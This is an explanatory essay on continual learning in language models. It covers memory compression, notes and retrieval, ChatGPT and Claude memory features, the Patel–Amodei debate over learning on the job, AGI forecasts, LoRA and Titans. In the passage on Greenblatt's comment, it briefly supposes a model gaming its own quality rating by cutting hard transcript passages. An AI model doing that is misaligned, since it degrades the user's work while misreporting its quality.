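Developers can shrink the cache in several ways. The Llama example already uses one, grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share a key-value head (*GQA*, 2023). The model has 64 query heads, and without sharing, its cache would be eight times as large. *MoE-nD* (2026) lists other methods: storing each number with fewer bits, dropping tokens that seem unimportant, replacing the keys and values with shorter lists that approximate them, and letting neighbouring layers share one set of keys and values. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) surveys results and puts the feasible reduction at 4 to 20 times.

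The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone much further by building compression into the model before training. The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merges the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry. In some layers, a small component then scores the merged entries and passes only the most relevant to the main attention step. The most recent tokens stay uncompressed. At a million tokens, the cache is about 2% of the size of a standard one with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. The later model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also shares entries across layers and stores most of them as 4-bit numbers. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token.

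| Design | Bytes per token | 1 million tokens | 25 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama example without shared heads | 2,621,440 | 2.6 TB | 65.5 TB |
| Llama example | 327,680 | 328 GB | 8.2 TB |
| Llama example with 4-bit numbers | 81,920 | 82 GB | 2.0 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.9 GB | 22 GB |

A year of work would take up 22 GB, which fits on a single processor. But DeepSeek's model accepts at most a million tokens, or ten days of work at this rate. Context length therefore limits such a model more than storage does.

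The loss of accuracy from compression is less certain. Some of the methods in *Unified AI Gateway* reportedly cut memory to a quarter with almost no loss. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that, on difficult tasks with long documents, the methods they tried got rapidly worse when compressing by more than a factor of two. The findings probably differ because the tests were different. *KV Cache Offloading for Context-Intensive Tasks* (2026) reports that one popular method loses almost nothing when a task needs only a little of the context, but that coarse compression of the keys is likely to cause retrieval errors when a task needs a lot of it. An agent that relies on a year of detailed experience would face the second kind of task.

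### What retrieval, notes and summaries lose

Text takes little space, so an agent can store its history outside the context window and load only what it needs. *MemGPT* (2023) compares this to an operating system, which moves data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. In the most common form of retrieval, the software splits the stored text into passages and turns each into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar subjects get similar lists. It then turns the current question into a list too and loads the passages with the closest lists into the context window.

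Retrieval keeps the original wording, but the model sees only what the search finds. Suppose a bookkeeping agent has stored three thousand emails from clients, and its employer asks which clients tend to pay late after a price rise. No single email contains the answer, so retrieving the ten emails closest to the question won't be enough. The agent would have had to notice the pattern earlier and write it down.

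A note file can record a conclusion from many cases in one line, but it leaves out the cases, so a later reader can't easily tell whether the conclusion was right. A skill file contains instructions for a type of task, sometimes with ready-made code, and the harness loads it when such a task comes up. Skill files work best for procedures that somebody can put into words. They would be less useful for tasks like judging from the tone of an email whether a client is about to leave.

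Compaction replaces a long history with a summary when the context window fills up. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Context Language Models* on simple tasks, with a 32,000-token limit and inputs up to 24 times that long. In one task the model had to retain certain items word for word, and in another it had to keep a Sudoku board up to date as moves came in. The summaries lost some information and sometimes contained details that were not in the input. Rewriting was also wasteful in the Sudoku task, because the model had to write out the whole board again for every move.

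Shao and colleagues let the model edit its context directly, as if it were an ordinary file. On a test of research questions, this gave 11.4% higher accuracy than the best existing method, with about a fifth less computation. The keys and values of later tokens depend on earlier tokens, so after an edit in the middle of the context, the system must normally recompute everything that follows. Shao and colleagues found that the system could keep using the outdated keys and values with no measurable loss, which saved 35% of the computation.

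They also had a model improve its own instructions for managing context. After each round of practice, a second model read the records and proposed new versions of a skill file, and the software kept the version that scored best on separate tasks. Accuracy on tasks not used in this process rose by up to 35.9 points, with the weights unchanged.

### Agentic context engineering

Agentic context engineering, or ACE, applies the same idea to whole jobs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Context Engineering*, 2025) designed it after seeing an earlier system lose its notes. That system had a model rewrite all its notes after every task. After 60 tasks, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

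ACE stores its notes as separate items and never rewrites the whole file. Each item has an identifier and counters for how often it has helped or misled the agent. A language model plays three roles in turn. The Generator attempts a task and marks which notes were useful. The Reflector examines the attempt and draws lessons from it. The Curator turns the lessons into a few new or revised items, which ordinary software then adds to the file. The software also removes near-duplicates.

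For example, an agent totaling a user's payments for the year might read only the first page of results and get the sum wrong. The Reflector might identify that the payment tool returns results in pages, and the Curator would then add an instruction to request further pages until one comes back empty, leaving the other notes unchanged. In the update rule for continual learning, this changes the persistent state s while θ stays fixed.

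Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications, such as email and file storage, that the agent operates by writing code. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was used for all three roles, so no knowledge could pass from a stronger model to a weaker one. Each score below is the average of two measures of success over a normal and a harder set of tasks.

| Method | AppWorld score (%) |
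|---|---|
| Agent without adaptation | 42.4 |
| Training examples placed in the context | 46.0 |
| GEPA, which repeatedly revises the agent's instructions | 46.4 |
| ACE with correct answers during practice | 59.4 |
| ACE without correct answers | 57.2 |

Experience thus raised the score by 17 points, and lessons drawn from the practice tasks helped far more than the raw examples. Most of the gain came from the basic scheme, which scored 55.1% without the separate Reflector or repeated passes over the practice tasks.

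ACE did nearly as well without the correct answers because the agent could see whether its code ran or failed. Results in finance were less consistent. On a task of labelling items in company reports, practice with correct answers raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3%, but when the agent had to learn during the test without them, accuracy fell to 67.3%. On a financial calculation task, ACE improved accuracy even without the answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor feedback can fill the notes with misleading lessons. Poor feedback can also teach a model the wrong lessons when developers train its weights, though a bad note is easier to remove than a bad change to the weights.

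A long file of notes costs less to use than its length suggests, because the provider can reuse the cached keys and values for text that stays the same from one prompt to the next. In a test with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, caching covered 91.8% of the input tokens and cut input costs by 82.6%. The test measured these savings at the evaluation stage, and an agent that kept revising its notes might save less.

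ACE follows a fixed procedure for writing notes. A successor, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), revises the procedure as well as the notes. Its method needed 4.8 times fewer practice attempts than ACE to reach a higher training accuracy, and the contexts it wrote ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task.

### Memory in ChatGPT and Claude

The memory features of the leading chat products also use notes and retrieval. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from late 2026, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected applications such as Gmail. It does not keep every detail, and it looks for earlier material only when this is likely to improve a response. Users can read, correct or delete a summary of what it remembers.

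The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from 2024, kept a list of saved facts. OpenAI later admitted that using it could feel like talking to someone who jots down a few notes and forgets everything else, and that the notes went out of date. In April 2025 the company added a background process called "dreaming", which goes through past chats and updates the memory without being asked. It released a stronger version in June 2026. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% in a year and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%.

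Claude saves its memories as separate topics during a conversation, as Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. An older version summarised the user's chats once a day. Paying users can also have Claude search their past chats by retrieval. Each project has a separate memory. Cowork, Claude's tool for longer tasks, shares the chat memory when it runs in the cloud. By default Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health or religion, and it never saves some information, such as government identity numbers, even on request.

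These features mostly give the assistant information about its user. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows preferences and accounts for the passage of time, but these tests would not show whether it gets better at a job. Separately, OpenAI may use conversations from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user opts out. This can change the weights of a later model, but that model is shared by everyone, so the user who gave a correction gets no special benefit from it.

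### Knowledge in context and knowledge in weights

Training often teaches a model less about new facts than reading them does, which weakens Sutton's objection that such systems' weights never change. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information in two ways, by fine-tuning the model on it or by placing it in the context window. They then asked questions that required the model to go beyond the exact wording.

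One test used the reversal curse, a weakness that earlier researchers had found in fine-tuned models. A model trained on sentences that name a fictional celebrity and then describe her can recall the description from the name, but often not the name from the description. In the test, the model saw a description and had to choose among four names. After fine-tuning, it was right almost 0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, because it always preferred names that had come after a description in training. With the same sentences in its context, it was right nearly every time.

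This happens partly because training on "name, then description" raises the probability of the description given the name, but does not directly raise the probability of the name given the description. A model with the sentence in its context can use attention to find the description and connect it with the name.

Context also did better than fine-tuning at simple logic, such as inferring from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Its advantage was smaller in a large body of connected facts about 110 invented categories, where fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Neither method did well when the model knew only which larger group a category belonged to and had to infer everything else. Longer contexts also caused interference, which is partly why Lampinen and colleagues included only an eighth of the documents from their largest sets.

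Changing the training data largely removed the disadvantage of fine-tuning. The researchers put the documents in a model's context, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set worked about as well as putting the documents in context, and in many cases better. So the weights can hold the knowledge in a flexible form, but ordinary training on the original sentences doesn't achieve this.

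Eyuboglu and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a small KV cache to stand in for a long document. When they trained the cache to predict the document's text, it memorised the text perfectly but made the model worse at answering other kinds of questions. When they trained it on question-and-answer conversations that the model had generated about the document, the model performed as well as it did with the full document in context, using 38.6 times less memory. The method also worked on a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few speakers, even though the textbook was too long for the model's context window. Such a cache is hard to place in the debate over what counts as learning, because gradient training produces it but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

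These comparisons mostly concern facts, and practising a skill may be different. Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-weight model on research tasks in which it managed its own context, and its accuracy rose from 28.8% to 42.5%. Their written skill file also produced a large gain, but on a different test, so the two results don't show which method teaches the skill better.

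## From June 2025: the dispute over whether AI must learn on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks today's models lack the ability to get better with practice. In June 2025 he described spending more than a hundred hours trying to make language models useful in producing his show (Patel, 2025). They cleaned up transcripts, suggested clips to post and co-wrote essays with him, and he rated the results five out of ten. It bothered him more that the rating never rose. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. He found no way to get the same improvement from a model, so he kept hiring people.

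His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they improve with practice.
2. A language model begins every session with the abilities it had at release, and its user can pass on earlier lessons only as text.
3. Text cannot carry most of the skill that comes with practice.
4. So a language model cannot improve at a job as an employee does.
5. Most white-collar jobs need a worker who improves in this way.
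6. So if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have gone.

The last line was a reply to Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher. Bricken had said on the podcast that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stalled, because data on the tasks is easy to collect. Patel agreed that models would take over many tasks but doubted that they could hold down jobs.

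### Can written notes carry a skill?

Patel supports the claim about text with an analogy. A student tries to play the saxophone, and as soon as she makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however often the teacher refines the notes.

Patel is surely right about the saxophone, but his analogy makes the model's position look worse than it is. Every student in the analogy is a beginner, whereas a model that reads notes about editing transcripts already knows a great deal about writing. Playing an instrument also depends on movements that nobody can fully describe, while Patel's own tasks start and end with text. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to the essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the notes can run to hundreds of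 thousands of tokens, and that the teacher can send in the same student in the same state of mind as many times as she likes.

One of Patel's examples counts against him. When he writes an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites one from scratch and shows it his version, its next suggestions are good. He complains that the model loses this understanding of his style when the session ends. But the model got it from a single paragraph, which he could save. Mowshowitz suggests collecting such examples and putting them into the context window at the start of a session.

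Patel's other example is harder to answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, summarises its session when the context fills up. Afterwards it often undid an improvement that Patel and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz would put the reason in a code comment. This would work when somebody recognised the reason as important at the time. But an editor's sense of what an audience likes comes from hundreds of small observations, and the editor may not know which of them matter until months later. So noticing a lesson and writing it down seems to be a bigger difficulty for notes than expressing it in text.

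### Learning by training instead

Patel considered training as an alternative to notes and rejected it. He argued that his editors would not have become good if someone had needed to build a special training environment for each part of their work. He could imagine a model that turned his feedback into practice problems for itself, but thought this sounded really hard.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought this was the weak point. In a comment on Patel's essay, he agreed that learning on the job is very useful and that massive white-collar automation would need further progress. But his best guess is that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning, and that they don't need anyone to build them a special environment for it.

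According to Greenblatt, models are worse than people at learning on the job for two reasons. They learn less from each piece of feedback, and they judge their own work less reliably when training rewards them for a favorable verdict. For example, a model trained on transcripts it considers readable might learn to cut the difficult passages, which would improve its own rating but ruin the transcript. Greenblatt considers both weaknesses matters of degree and says AI is improving at both. He thought simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcasting tasks, but that no company had made this easy to use.

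Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, described in another comment how such training might become continual. The developer would fine-tune the model again every week, and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from the model's real work. In the scenario, the developer uses this crude solution in early 2027 and replaces it with better methods by the middle of the year. Such repeated fine-tuning would need a remedy for forgetting that still works after hundreds of rounds.

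Patel said he would bet at even odds on 2028 for an AI that could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing missing invoices by email. His even-odds date for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person was 2032. He saw no obvious way to add such learning to current models, but pointed out that GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on earlier dates for both. Kokotajlo put even odds on flexible online learning by the end of 2028. He expected AI to be writing software at a superhuman level by then and to speed up the research, so that ideas that might otherwise have come in 2032 would come in 2028 instead.

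Patel expected AI to become extremely capable in the long run. Copies of a model could merge what they had learned, which people can't do, so a model that learned on the job would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. He thought it might become superintelligent quite rapidly without any further advance in algorithms. The disagreement about 2032 was therefore also about when AI would transform the world.

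### The big world hypothesis

Some researchers share Patel's diagnosis. Transformer reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with it on Patel's podcast later in 2025. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that an AI that could learn like a human would have to collect its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb what it learned without overwriting what it already knew. Liu said nobody had yet demonstrated this.

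Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed go further, and have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that "all learning is continual", and that the phrase "continual learning" would have made no sense before the recent excitement about AI. He estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, though the published tests of that method did not measure forgetting. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

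Their main argument is the big world hypothesis, which says that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent believes about the world is therefore an approximation, and the agent has to keep updating it as it goes.

Suppose an outcome y depends on an input x by the rule y = x², but an agent can store only a single weight w and predict wx. The best weight is about 1 when x is close to 1 and about 3 when x is close to 3, so no fixed weight works in both places, even though the rule never changes. An agent that keeps adjusting w to its recent experience can predict well in either place. More training before release would not help an agent with a fixed w, because its problem is that it can store too little, not that it has seen too little data. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" for the same reason, because a simulator is also smaller than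 the world.

This is a good argument that something in an agent must keep changing, but it need not be the weights. A language model could work out the right w for the region it is in from the last few pairs of x and y in its context window. In his interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic recalled an early model doing nearly this when he gave it a list of house sizes and prices, which it continued by performing a rough linear regression. In the update rule for continual learning, the big world hypothesis requires a change in θ or s, and an agent with good notes changes s. Sutton and Javed would also have to show that the part of the world an agent deals with at work is too big for it to track with its context and notes. That is plausible for a robot that works for years in a changing city, but less so for an assistant that handles one firm's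 invoices.

### A score of zero for memory

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure how far AI was from general intelligence. Their *A Definition of AGI* starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human mental abilities, which nearly every major intelligence test since the late 1990s has relied on. Psychologists built the model from a century of test results by looking at which scores tend to rise and fall together from person to person. Hendrycks and colleagues rated AI on each ability and averaged the ratings. According to *Continual Learning*, a blog essay about the paper, the score for storing long-term memories was effectively zero.

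How much a zero matters depends on how one averages. The generalised mean of n scores is

M_p = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

and p = 1 gives the ordinary average, which Hendrycks and colleagues used. Suppose a system scores 80% on nine abilities and zero on memory. Its ordinary average is 72%, so the missing memory costs it only 8 points. With p = ½ the result falls to 65%, and as p approaches zero the result does too. A low p makes sense if the abilities depend on one another, since a worker who forgets everything overnight loses more than a tenth of her usefulness. Fourati, a critic of the paper, proposed a measure derived from the generalised mean for this reason. Nothing in the psychology of human test scores settles the right value of p for machines, because people with a normal mind and no long-term memory are very rare.

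*Continual Learning* goes further and argues that any confident date for AGI is an illusion, because forecasters can extend a trend in language or reasoning but a score stuck at zero offers no trend. The argument depends on not counting retrieval and notes as memory, and the essay treats them as workarounds that create only an illusion of it. If they do count, there is something to extrapolate, such as the 17 points that agents gained from their notes in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. The essay is more convincing when it separates storing an experience from learning from it. A home robot with a perfect log of which plants it watered last week would pass a test of storage but might still water them badly.

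### From "cannot learn on the job" to "not general"

If Patel is right that models cannot learn a job as people do, then almost by definition they are not general-purpose in the learning sense. They could still be general-purpose in the breadth sense, which only requires a model to do many different things competently.

Patel's own standard is closer to breadth. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) suggests defining AGI as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. A system that never learned anything after release could in principle meet this standard if its training had covered everything the jobs required. Patel's argument therefore also depends on the claim that jobs are full of things nobody can teach in advance. His example is a dinner conversation in which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage,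 a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and a developer could easily train for it. Patel thinks this misses the point, because it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, when a human assistant would pick up both from a few remarks.

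Amodei answered that a model can often read what a person has to learn. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can load it into its context window at once. He said that unfamiliarity with the code, or not having worked at the company for a year, was not among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code. Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code serves as an external memory and few other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it implies that context is enough wherever the knowledge exists in readable form.

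They then applied this to video editing. Patel asked when a model would be as good as an editor who had worked for him for six months. Amodei imagined a model that would study Patel's earlier interviews and the history of edits, read viewers' comments and question the staff. He guessed there was a roughly even chance of this within one to three years. Such records could probably supply much of what a human editor learns in six months, but some of it comes only from Patel's reactions to edits that nobody has made yet.

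Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, objects to using people as the standard. On his blog Interconnects, he argues that language models reason differently from humans and that systems built from them will also learn continually in their own way. He calls the problem Patel describes a systems problem rather than a learning problem. He says hardly anyone has put all the relevant records of their job into a form that a model can read. Lambert had not done it himself, although all his writing for the blog, only about 500,000 tokens, would already fit in some models' context windows. With more context, better retrieval and continued scaling, he expects systems that look indistinguishable from continual learners. He forecast better management of context in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027.

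Lambert concedes that models without such memory features would be hopeless at continual learning, and that this route may not lead to what AI leaders call superintelligence. The route also depends on long contexts working well. Patel told Amodei that people find models get worse as contexts grow, and that six months of experience might need 10 million or 100 million tokens. Amodei called this an engineering problem. He said quality may fall because developers train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones, and that the remedy is to train on longer contexts and find the memory to serve them. Even Patel's lower figure is ten times the context length that DeepSeek's most compact model accepts.

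At a public event, François Chollet asked Patel how learning on the fly differs from the ability to adapt to a new task, since they sounded to him like the same thing. Lambert quotes the exchange. The two are very nearly the same under Chollet's definition of intelligence, and a model that adapts in its context window gets credit for it. Patel also wants the learning to last, so that an AI editor would still have the skill next month and keep improving it.

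### Why build training environments?

Patel's December essay pointed out that AI companies were paying suppliers to build reinforcement learning environments, practice settings with automatic scoring, to teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. People, he noted, don't practice in advance on every piece of software they might need. He quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared training models this way to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which companies paid specialists to turn their knowledge into rules.

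Amodei denies that the aim is to teach every skill. He compares the environments to the text used in pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection, largely fan fiction as he remembers it, and did not generalise well to other kinds of text, whereas GPT-2 generalised better after learning from a broad sample of the internet. He expects that training on a wide enough range of practice tasks will likewise produce skill at tasks that nobody included. If he is right, Patel's two possibilities leave out a third, that training on many skills could produce a model that learns new ones.

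A company that expected a humanlike learner in three years would make the same purchases, because it would still want a product that could use Excel this year. Patel accepts a version of this argument for common tools such as browsers and terminals, because it makes sense to teach those once for everybody. But he thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

The companies have kept buying environments. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) described a $10 billion industry that sells them by the thousand to the leading developers, for work as specialised as cross-border leveraged buyouts. By Patel's December reasoning, these purchases would mean the developers still did not expect a humanlike learner soon. But by then some developers were forecasting very fast progress, as was Patel, so the purchases are weak evidence either way.

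Patel also doubted that this kind of training would keep producing gains. He cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computation to give a boost comparable to one GPT generation. Amodei said that Anthropic saw steady gains from it on a wide variety of tasks, in proportion to the logarithm of the training time. On such a trend, each equal improvement requires multiplying the training time again. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that Ord's estimate was too pessimistic for subjects where a computer can check the answers, but they don't show how far it holds for work like editing.

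### How much practice a model needs

Continual learning would not by itself reduce the amount of data a model needs to learn, and some people regard that need as a deeper obstacle than fixed weights. In June 2026 Patel estimated that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and a million at 200 trillion.

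The ratio is striking, but it is the wrong comparison for learning a job, because pretraining, unlike a baby's learning, starts from random weights. Amodei suggests that pretraining partly plays the role that evolution played for people, which puts it somewhere between evolution and learning within a lifetime. He admits that the difference in efficiency is a puzzle and guesses that it won't matter. The relevant comparison for employment is between an educated adult and a pretrained model given the same new task. The model sometimes learns such a task very well within its context window, as when it learned what "foo" and "bar" meant from a dozen labelled sentences.

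Patel's better example for the fair comparison is that a person can learn within hours to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control. As he had argued in December, this shows that existing hardware can do useful work and that the missing part is the algorithm. Without an algorithm that learns that quickly, companies have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

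Greenblatt expects developers to largely get around poor data efficiency, because they can train a model once and deploy it many times. A skill that takes 10,000 worked examples at $50 each costs $500,000 to teach, or 50 cents per customer if a million customers need it. If only one laboratory needs it, the laboratory is better off teaching an assistant. Poor data efficiency is therefore most limiting for skills specific to one workplace, which is where Patel says jobs are hardest to automate.

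Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ computational operations, and he expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ before long, over 3,000 times as many. At that scale, an AI that learned as much as a person does from the same data and computation would become vastly superhuman almost at once. He inferred that AI would either remain less efficient than people for some time or need much more computation per example to match them. He thought AI would probably automate AI research before it learned on the job as efficiently as the best people do.

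### From "not general" to "little economic effect"

Patel's estimate of under 25% still allows for an enormous effect, such as the loss of a fifth of white-collar jobs. He was arguing against the claim that the AI of 2025, with no further progress, would change the economy more than the internet did.

Mowshowitz thinks that models stuck at roughly their 2025 level could still have a transformational impact, though he notes that "transformational" has no agreed definition. He argues that if models didn't fit a job designed for humans, companies would rearrange the work around what the models do well. He also points out how much employers already spend on making people useful. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency, and many other employees earn their firms nothing for years. Few companies had invested on that scale in adapting an AI to one role,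 partly because a better model would soon replace it. If progress stalled, the investment would become worthwhile. This answers Bricken's critics fairly well for large occupations in which people do similar work, but less well for Patel's editors.

Patel read AI companies' revenue as evidence for his side. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and in December 2025 he put that revenue about four orders of magnitude lower. He dismisses as "cope" the common explanation that firms adopt new technology slowly. Following the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he argues that skilled immigrants find work quickly, and that an AI as capable as a person would be easier to hire than any human. It could read a company's files in minutes, and an employer could hire another copy of one that had already done the job well.

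Amodei answered that Claude Code was equally easy for any programmer to set up, yet start-ups adopted new features many months before large companies, which have to complete legal, security and budget reviews. Both use the same model, so its abilities can't explain the difference. But a delay of months does not explain a gap of several orders of magnitude, and Amodei did not claim that it did. He said he did not believe AI was "basically at AGI". He also said that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025, and argued that existing methods could produce trillions of dollars in revenue without continual learning.

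People's sense of being more productive with AI is poor evidence that they are. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt faster using AI on code they knew well but got about 20% less done. Amodei said the benefit inside Anthropic was unmistakable, and in early 2026 he put the total speed-up at 15–20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months before. That gain is real but far from replacing programmers. It supports both the view that models without continual learning can have large effects and Patel's view that doing many of a job's tasks is different from doing the job.

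### What changed by November 2026

People at Anthropic were the most confident that continual learning would soon be solved. In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that it was "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas later predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, as Transformer reported. In February 2026 Amodei said there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

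By Patel's standard, it had not happened. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he repeated the saxophone analogy and wrote that AI could not do whole jobs as competently as people if it had to rely on text files written from session to session. On 24 November he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still described current AI as worse than humans at almost everything. But Douglas had not agreed to use Patel's video editing as the test, and "satisfying" is vague enough that someone with Lambert's view of learning might accept agents with good memory systems as meeting it.

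Patel (2026) nevertheless shortened his forecast sharply in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more, but he now expected it by 2030 and thought it could come as early as 2027. He changed his forecast because he had come to believe that AI would automate AI research first and that the automated researchers would find whatever was missing, not because he had decided that learning on the job was unnecessary. The evaluation group METR had reported that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI.

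This is close to what Kokotajlo told Patel in June 2025. Patel rejected it that December, writing that it was "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build a humanlike learner. He changed his mind after AI, still without that ability, solved mathematics problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. It did so through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He thinks this kind of work is even more useful in machine learning than in mathematics, because developers care whether a method improves the model and seldom need a theory of why.

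The argument works only if automated researchers can measure their progress towards humanlike learning. A listener, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the difficulty is in turning vague aims into measures that a system can't exploit. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. That would measure sample efficiency directly, but it is further from measuring what his editors do, because a game has a score and his audience's taste has to be inferred. He is relying on successful methods spreading from one area to others, as happened with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was originally built for translation.

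Others moved in the same direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By late November he expected superintelligence in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gave a somewhat less than 50% chance that an AI could take over AI research in 2027, and warned that some people were now treating superintelligence that year as the default. Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would make AI more competent than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040, though he expected AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store by the end of 2027.

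## From late 2024: methods that update the weights after training

Greenblatt's remedy for Patel's podcast, simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning, requires a cheap way to change a model's weights for one user. The most common is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The developer leaves a matrix of weights W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. The model then computes with

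W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they have 131,072 weights to train, less than 1% of the number in W. B starts at zero, so the adapter initially has no effect. Transformer compares the memory an adapter needs to that of one short iPhone video. Google lets its business customers adjust Gemini models with adapters.

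An adapter lasts because the customer can save it and load it again for every session. The original weights don't change, but this doesn't prevent catastrophic forgetting, because the adapter adds BAx to the output for every input x, including old kinds of input. In the two-weight model of forgetting, training an adapter on task B alone still spoils task A, because nothing makes the second weight rise to 2. Removing the adapter restores performance on task A, but the model then loses what it learned for task B.

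A separate adapter for each skill avoids the interference, but the skills then can't build on each other. Adapters also have limited capacity. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less.

### Titans: a memory made of weights

An adapter changes only when somebody runs a training job. Titans, a design that Google researchers first published in December 2024, has a part whose weights change while the model reads. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine attention over a limited stretch of recent text with a small network that serves as long-term memory. Each token yields a key k and a value v, as in ordinary attention. Attention keeps these in an ever longer list, whereas the memory network M has a fixed size and learns to output v when it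 receives k. Its error on a token is

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

After each token, the memory's weights change according to

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − γₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gradient ∇ℓ is large when the memory predicted the value badly, so Behrouz and colleagues call it surprise. γ is the step size, η sets how much of the previous change carries over (the momentum), and α sets how much of the old memory decays. The model computes all three from the token.

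Suppose the memory is a single number m, which starts at 0, and the key 1 appears twice in the text, each time with the value 2. The gradient is then 2(m − 2). Let γ = 0.25, η = 0.2 and α = 0.1.

| | Gradient | Change S | Memory m afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 2(0 − 2) = −4 | 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Second time | 2(1 − 2) = −2 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.7 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.7 = 1.6 |

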